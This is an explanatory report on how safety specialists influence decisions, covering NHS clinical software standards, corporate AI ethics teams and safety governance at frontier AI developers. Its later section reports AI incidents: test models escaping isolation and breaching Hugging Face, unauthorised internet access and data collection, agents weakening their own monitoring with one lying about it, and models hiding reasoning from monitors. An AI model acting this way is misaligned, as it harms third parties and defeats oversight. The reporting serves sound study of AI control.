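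His point about lost reports explains only part of the gap. It can't explain why hospitals lacked their own assessments for about 78% of deployments, since a hospital should know whether it has done one.

The argument about old systems is stronger, but Oskrochi and colleagues give examples of faults that went unnoticed for years. From 2009 to 2016, an error in one general practice system's version of QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, affected at least 260,000 patients. A failure in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. Long use is therefore weak evidence of safety when nobody would notice a fault, but the study doesn't show that a safety case would have found either fault.

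There is better evidence that health software can contribute to harm. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* describes a review of 63 investigation reports on electronic patient records, published in November 2025. In one case, a four-year-old girl needed 1,520 units of a blood-thinning drug twice a day, but someone using an electronic prescribing system prescribed 15,000, almost ten times as much. But nobody has compared injuries from software with and without safety reports.

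Such a comparison would also have to account for bad reports. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reports they counted, and they mention safety cases that were lightly edited templates or copies of another hospital's. So the 17.3% may include software that nobody examined properly, though the 70.1% probably also includes plenty of safe software.

### A legal duty and a check at purchase

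It is unclear how binding the standards have been. Oskrochi and colleagues call them a legal requirement, and NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that following them is "legally required". But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since strengthened the law. A duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 that duty can be extended to software suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

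A stronger duty may not change much if nobody checks compliance. The national programme's certificate worked without a special law because suppliers had to satisfy the reviewers before their systems could go live. A hospital's purchasing department could similarly refuse to sign a contract until it has read the safety case report. The product manager would then need the officer's approval to make the sale.

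HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has moved towards this idea for electronic prescribing software. HSSIB (2026) found that hospital trusts interpret the officer's responsibilities differently. It recommended robust assurance that manufacturers comply with the relevant standards before the NHS considers them for its procurement frameworks, which are lists of suppliers that hospitals can buy from. It also wants the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to look at whether hospitals follow DCB0160. A single check before a supplier joins the list would serve many hospitals, which might also reduce the duplicated work Pavard complains about.

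NHS England is now reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They said the existing ways of securing compliance were not enough and called for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspections. They also wanted the rules to depend more on how risky a product is, and to cover AI and software that changes constantly.

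NHS England then held a public consultation, which closed on 11 September 2026. It asked whether the standards should still require a clinical safety officer, whether the role needs a clearer definition and whether officers need protected time for safety work. It plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposed changes.

The consultation put less emphasis on enforcement than the focus groups had. Its listed options for helping organisations comply are mostly templates, training, guidance and mentoring. Respondents could write in penalties or inspections, but the only listed option resembling a check at purchase is certification of products or suppliers.

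## AI ethics teams at technology companies, 2018 to 2026

Many technology companies hired people to work on AI ethics, although no rule required it. English health standards, by contrast, require software manufacturers to appoint a clinical safety officer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of serious work on AI ethics to 2018. The new staff measured whether products worked worse for some groups of people, documented how models reached decisions and tried to anticipate harm. They borrowed some methods from the privacy, security and usability specialists who had sought influence inside technology companies before them. By their own account, the ethics staff could usually measure a problem but often couldn't get anyone to fix it.

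### Volunteers and the idea of a veto

Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen worked on AI ethics alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. Several organisations created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Most organisations acted when the press or a regulator pushed them, so some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem.

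Most of the interviewees hoped for a release gate, with an ethics review before any new feature shipped. A more ambitious idea, a veto, came from a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups of people from industry, academia, government and civil society discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to stop an AI system, and their decision would be final. That is more power than any of the specialists at Microsoft, Meta or Amazon had, and one mistaken objection could end a useful product. The workshop participants already cared about the subject, and their fictional company had no investors to satisfy.

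### Persuasion without authority

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. They found that product teams were generally friendly until the ethics staff's advice threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of someone's product.

Ethics staff therefore relied on tact. One found out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product". These methods depend on knowing people, which was difficult because companies reorganised so often. One intern had three bosses in three months.

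The same intern worked for a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unrestricted than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence. Amazon's designers similarly struggled to put a figure on lost trust.

Some AI ethics teams seem to have been easy for managers to overlook. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness problems rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had an AI ethics team. Only six replied, a tiny sample, and just one of them had heard of such a team.

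Objecting could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to eventually have to act as a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him.

### Piggybacking on the privacy review

Ethics staff had more success when they used a procedure that product teams already had to follow. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) calls this "piggybacking". The study covered 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including a data scientist who had written a checklist to help product teams notice racial bias. The company rejected the checklist several times. But every product team already had to answer ten privacy questions before a launch, so a teammate suggested adding the fairness questions to those ten. Product teams then had to answer them before shipping, and people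 elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness.

The questions could make a team think about bias, but they didn't require it to fix anything. Fairness and privacy can also conflict. A company can more easily test whether a product works equally well for Black and white users if it knows their race, but a privacy reviewer might prefer that it not collect that information. The data scientist wanted to explore such trade-offs openly instead of slipping fairness questions into a privacy form, and doubted that the arrangement could last. The arrangement also depends on privacy review staying strong, and Meta later automated most of its own privacy review.

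Other practitioners made use of engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any without a fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Another admitted that such numbers were often an inaccurate proxy for the harm.

### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues looked more closely at whether any of this changed products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 engineers, product managers, researchers and others at eight companies. Half the interviewees worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly sell to other businesses.

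One ethics worker had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers, "but we didn't have a product". The team had to find products to work on, and no product team had to work with it. Those that did often had a member with a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare, so ethics staff could end up working where they were welcome instead of where the danger was greatest. Even a product team that agreed to work with them might not help much. One product team gave them no way to test the version that customers would use, so they had to write programs to collect its output themselves.

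Ethics teams tried to depend less on goodwill by building tools. They developed a measurement for one product, showed that it worked and then added it to systems the whole company used. At some companies, engineers who tested a new version of a product on real users automatically saw fairness results beside the business results. But an engineer can ignore a bad fairness result. As one participant put it, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Google's security engineers had taken a similar approach, but Google's compiler rejects unsafe code.

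Companies with more established ethics teams had compulsory release procedures. Product teams had to submit documentation, and reviewers could require essential changes before launch and defer others. These procedures strengthened the ethics staff's position but did not give them the final say. At one company with well-defined procedures, an applied scientist who joined a high-priority launch three months before the ship date was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

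The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that the product team saw as an exciting feature to sell. The product team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The ethics team thus made the product more restricted than it would otherwise have been, but lost on the feature the product team cared about most.

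Ethics staff had the most influence when they could present their concern as a legal problem. Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in advertising or on documenting models because of existing or expected laws. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

Ethics staff also found it useful to argue that their work improved product quality. Product teams had their own reasons to fix a language model that invents facts or insults people, because it is harder to sell. Ethics staff gained power during crises and tense periods such as elections, when companies worried more about their reputation. This power was temporary, but some of the work lasted. For example, one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content grew into a broader project.

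Ahlawat and colleagues call the result of these tactics "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Minimum viable ethics covers a narrow set of concerns that the company already has some other reason to address. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a change would hurt the product's results and there was no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

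Work on problems that affected few users was also hard to justify. An engineer wanted to promote better local community content, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the team's main goals. At another company, a team that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users moved to legal compliance. Justifying ethics work on business grounds could even make a product worse. For example, a company can avoid embarrassment by blocking outputs that mention certain identities, but the product then leaves out people with those identities.

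Still, a fairness fix protects users just as well if the company made it to avoid a lawsuit. Several participants also did not want the final say. They thought they should provide good information and product managers should weigh it against cost and usefulness. That division of work is reasonable for small trade-offs, but less convincing when the product manager's own success depends on launching on time.

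### How far to trust the interviews

Almost everything known about this work comes from people describing their own jobs. Of the 161 studies that Deng and Balayn's team reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The people who agree to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or company lawyers' advice. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately included people who had left, some of whom may have had grievances. As with other specialists, successes may be underreported.

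Interviews can explain how something happened, such as how fairness questions ended up on a privacy form. They can also show that people at different companies met the same obstacles, so a few bad managers are unlikely to explain the complaints. But they can't show how often ethics staff changed a product or whether users benefited. The staff often didn't know themselves, and many of Ahlawat's participants had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. Companies could collect better evidence by counting how often an update exceeds a limit on bias and gets approved anyway, as Ahlawat and colleagues suggest.

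### Google, Twitter and Microsoft

Three public disputes provide evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous interviews, though in each case the company and its critics gave different explanations.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says she was fired.

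Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later apologised for the way Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. The original dispute was about a publication, not a product, so it is weak evidence of how Google made launch decisions. But it affected ethics staff elsewhere, and many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as an example of the risks they faced.

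Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. After users complained that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces, the team tested it and published evidence of modest racial and gender differences. In 2021 Twitter began showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps. The public complaints probably helped the team bring about this change. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed nearly all of the team and about half of its total workforce. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Those losses don't explain why he cut this team more deeply than the rest of the company.

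Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated the team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

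Before it closed, the team had warned that an image generator could imitate living artists, and suggested blocking their names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. It also pointed out that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company had grown over the previous six years. Microsoft may have had more people working on responsible AI overall while losing the ones whose job was to help product teams put the rules into practice.

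### After the layoffs

Other companies moved their ethics staff closer to the people building AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where it builds its models. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which is part of its legal and policy organisation. Like other embedded specialists, the staff who moved may hear about problems earlier but find it harder to oppose their managers.

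The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that AI ethics work had become more routine. In studies published before 2023, a few enthusiasts often did the fairness testing, sometimes only after a public embarrassment. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular testing and oversight committees. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

But more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Ethics staff still had too few colleagues and too little time, and these shortages were worse at start-ups than at large companies. The reviewers warn that new roles and committees can become symbolic if they don't affect product decisions. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so Microsoft at least still pays people to study the problem.

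Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition can weaken ethics staff even when a company keeps its principles and committees. His comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies mainly on public documents, which rarely show who won an argument over a launch. One participant interviewed in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described the same pressure, and was tired of raising fairness "when every meeting ends with KPIs [performance targets] and deadlines".

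Most of the studies in the 2026 review are about older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions about people. The reviewers call for more research on generative AI and on the frontier developers, where separate teams work on more severe risks.

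## Safety teams at frontier AI developers: mandates, staff leverage and incidents

Safety teams at frontier AI developers work on dangers that most AI ethics teams never had to consider, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or breaks into another company's computers by itself. They have an advantage over the ethics teams because their companies have published policies on when they will hold a model back. But executives can reject the safety teams' advice and rewrite the policies. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training after its models got past its controls. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but held back new models nine months later.

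### Who can stop a model

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they tend to include conditions for halting development and some internal and external oversight. The policies differ in who decides whether to halt.

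Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also delay a launch, according to Peters's 2024 article *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

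A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore has to convince the advisory group, which has to convince the executives. If the executives refuse, only the committee can overrule them, and it relies on the company to tell it about the dispute. Nobody outside the company knows how often the committee has stepped in. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release.

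OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and must write down why it considers the risk acceptable. But whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability is partly a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, so an executive can easily dispute the safety staff's conclusion.

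Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that Anthropic set up to choose most of its directors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the officer's job in 2024. He was senior enough to stop a launch, but he also helped lead the research whose results he had to judge.

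Anthropic's record of changes to the policy shows that the trust gained some powers in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers help it find out about a danger, but to stop a release it would probably have to work through the directors it had chosen, which could take much longer than a launch.

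The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has accepted a safety case for it. Earlier versions named several internal councils that could do this. The framework does not specify who can overrule them, but Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so Google's top executives presumably can. The requirement applies to general release, which may not include models that Google calls experimental. In March 2025, Google let the public use one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks before it published the usual safety documentation. Google said it had already tested the model.

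All three companies have release gates at which senior people can stop a launch. None of these policies gives a veto to the researchers who do the tests.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test large models, and product teams want the same chips.

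Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never came close to getting the promised 20% and that the leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

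Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had laid the foundations for releasing powerful models safely and that nobody had a proven playbook for the work ahead. They did not say how much computing power the team had received.

The promise of computing power was also vague enough for people inside OpenAI to disagree about what it meant. It covered 20% of what the company had in July 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power tripled in a year, the team's share would fall below 7% of the total. OpenAI had not published a schedule either, so a manager could refuse a request in 2024 and say that the team would get its share by 2027. Leike had a public promise and a co-founder's support, but he still had to ask for chips from leaders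 who had products to launch.

Some of the people who left did not blame OpenAI. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over the alignment work (making AI systems behave as intended), moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and said he was not leaving because of a lack of support. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left that October because he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and OpenAI broke up his team as well.

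### What employees can do together

Frontier developers have trouble replacing their best researchers, so a threat to leave can work if enough people make it. Such a threat worked at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which controlled the company through a non-profit, dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

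The signatories included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Leike publicly called on the board to resign. Six months later both had left the company. A law firm's review concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, so the staff had not simply defeated a safety objection. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Still, the board held the clearest formal power in the company, the power to dismiss the chief executive, and could not use it against the wishes of nearly all the staff.

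Staff can use their leverage for any goal that enough of them share. In 2018 around 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protesters were a small minority of staff, but Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

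Employees who leave can also warn the public, but OpenAI used to make this financially risky. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking AI companies for anonymous ways to raise concerns with their boards and regulators.

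Anthropic has a formal channel for staff to report suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it prohibits retaliation. In early 2026 it added more ways to report and began letting employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The channel's strength depends on what the policy requires, and since February 2026 an employee who thinks Anthropic should pause can no longer complain that the policy requires it.

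### A model that nobody planned to release

In July 2026 OpenAI reduced some of its models' usual safeguards to test how well the models could attack computer systems. During the test, the models got out of the environment that was supposed to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

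The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a required check before release would not have stopped it. OpenAI was also not monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI already had the monitoring technology but used it only for the work it considered most dangerous.

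About the same time, OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI described its response to both problems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until they met new security rules. OpenAI wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and required stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI later released Astra models.

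These delays are better evidence of influence than anything in the ethics teams' interviews, because OpenAI gave up time on its most important work. But the public record does not show whether the pause was demanded by safety staff, security staff or executives frightened by what had happened.

During the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that senior staff in different teams now handled the separate risks. Specialists split up this way could miss a danger that involves several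 fields, unless Jain or someone who works closely with her is looking for it.

The second pause came a month later. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added protections.

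Under the August statement, safety, security and research staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule covered only the most serious alerts, and this one may not have qualified at first. Even so, staff took hours to act after the software raised the alert within minutes. They may have been unsure what they were seeing, or reluctant to stop an expensive job over a possible false alarm.

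OpenAI also began publishing cases in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. In one, a model in training obtained data from a government statistics website without authorisation. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 published cases by mid-October, most from May or June. A few days later ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two more in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. These cases are awkward for a company that relies so heavily on monitoring, though OpenAI did find and publish them.

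### Which of OpenAI's changes gave safety staff power

OpenAI's biggest change on paper came in its guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which say a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, a goal OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star".

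A safety case can stop a project only if somebody has the power to reject it. English hospitals lacked safety case reports for most of their software and used it anyway. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's guidelines say that several senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that each of them should be able to veto the training run. If OpenAI follows this, its head of safety can stop a run without first persuading anybody else, a power that no specialist at Microsoft, Meta or Amazon had over a product. The guidelines only recommend this, however, and OpenAI expects to revise them. The chief executive could also presumably overrule or replace the head of safety.

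The guidelines would also create consequences for research managers who neglect safety. The managers in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. Microsoft introduced a similar policy for security in 2024 and then loosened it, so the effect depends largely on how serious the consequences are.

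Two technical changes look sturdier. Under the guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Somebody then has to take responsibility for letting a costly run continue, whereas before, a worried employee had to take responsibility for interrupting it. OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers who wrote the job gave it no off switch. This makes an order to stop much more effective, but it does not settle who may give one.

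OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the first, research, OpenAI isolates and monitors the model because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. In the second, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. In the third, OpenAI may release the model to the public. A model must pass a safety review before entering the second or third stage.

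The review before staff use is the important addition, because an AI model can do damage as soon as its own developer connects it to anything valuable. Older safety policies concentrated on the public release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's document, however, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and the board committee oversees them. This is close to OpenAI's arrangement before July, but it applies at more stages. A review in which safety staff can advise but not refuse approval would mostly add procedure.

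The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The 20% that Leike's team was promised measures something different, but the two cases show the difference between promising resources to a team and requiring a safeguard. Leike's team had to ask for chips and could be refused. In August 2026, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for training and tests involving tools on its more capable models, but only after a break-in at another company. A research manager who wants to run such a job must therefore also provide the computing power to monitor it.

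### Anthropic and the duty to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, made a much stronger commitment than most specialists ever get. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The policy did change products. In its account of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on this higher level of protection in May 2025. The claim is the company's own, but it is plausible because the filters cost money and sometimes annoy harmless users, and a requirement with a date attached gave safety staff a reason to insist on them.

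Anthropic also changed the policy when it became inconvenient. In 2024 it found that it had completed some tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it switched on the new protections, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. There was an argument for each change, but Anthropic had the authority to make both itself.

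In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause, giving three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower and better studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. The research organisation RAND, for example, had called its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had also played a part, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

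The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and to write a risk report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was right.

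The blogger TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing in any AI company's safety commitments. The critics' best point is that the promise to pause required nothing of Anthropic while its models were weak, and Anthropic dropped it as they approached the levels where it might have had to pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

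Anthropic's defence is also reasonable. If it had stopped alone, less careful companies might have taken the lead. It says it could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have been the kind of decoupling Bromley and Powell describe, and an honest retreat is better.

Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic runs tests suggesting that a new model could do most of her colleagues' research without them, and the company has no adequate safeguards for such a model. Under the old policy, she could argue that Anthropic had to stop. Her managers could reply that the tests were inconclusive, and they might have been right. Under the new policy, she no longer has that rule to appeal to. She may now get her concern into a public report, but Anthropic can publish the report and carry on.

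That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to reverse roles. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's as long as its own safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

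### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

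These are anonymous sources, not a survey, so "many" could mean a large minority or a vocal few. But senior people had said similar things under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". If he says this in public and the company carries on at much the same speed, he presumably lacks the authority to slow it down or does not think slowing down alone would help.

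OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Six days later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Staff pressure may have contributed, but six days is a short time for a decision of this size, so Anthropic had probably been considering it before the article came out. By the spokesperson's own argument, the pause leaves much of the danger in place, because Anthropic can keep training the models and using them internally.

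Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Until February, Anthropic's own policy required it to hold back models in some circumstances. The November pause was voluntary, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

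### Whether safety researchers should join

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. The case for joining has become stronger in one respect, because the most dangerous models are now unavailable to outsiders. Nobody outside OpenAI could have monitored the model that attacked Hugging Face. Insiders can also have a solution ready when an incident makes executives listen, as Microsoft's security specialists did in 2002. OpenAI was able to extend its monitoring within weeks partly because its staff had already been working on it.

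Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made a more personal version of this case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thinks that AI could destroy humanity and that a wiser world would develop it much more cautiously. He took the job anyway because he expected to do some good by helping to shape the character of Anthropic's models.

One argument against joining a developer's safety team is that safety work can speed up AI development, because a company can sell a well-behaved model sooner and to more people. Another is that respected researchers lend a company credibility it may not deserve. In *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raymond Arnold (2024) urged the careers organisation to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs, including safety jobs, and cited the broken promise on computing power and the agreements that silenced former staff. 80,000 Hours kept listing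 some of OpenAI's safety and security roles.

Employees' views may also change after they join, because they are often paid partly in shares, have friends at the company and hear its reasons every day. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI, including people who worked on safety, signed the letter calling for the board to resign and reinstate Sam Altman. Hiring more safety-minded people would probably do little to shift what the staff as a whole want, since fifty new safety researchers at a company of 5,000 make up only 1% of it. The people most unhappy with a company's direction also tend to leave, so the safety staff who remain may be the least inclined to object.

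Resignations don't reliably slow AI development either. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety disagreements. OpenAI kept developing models, and Anthropic now also has models that its own staff are afraid to release.

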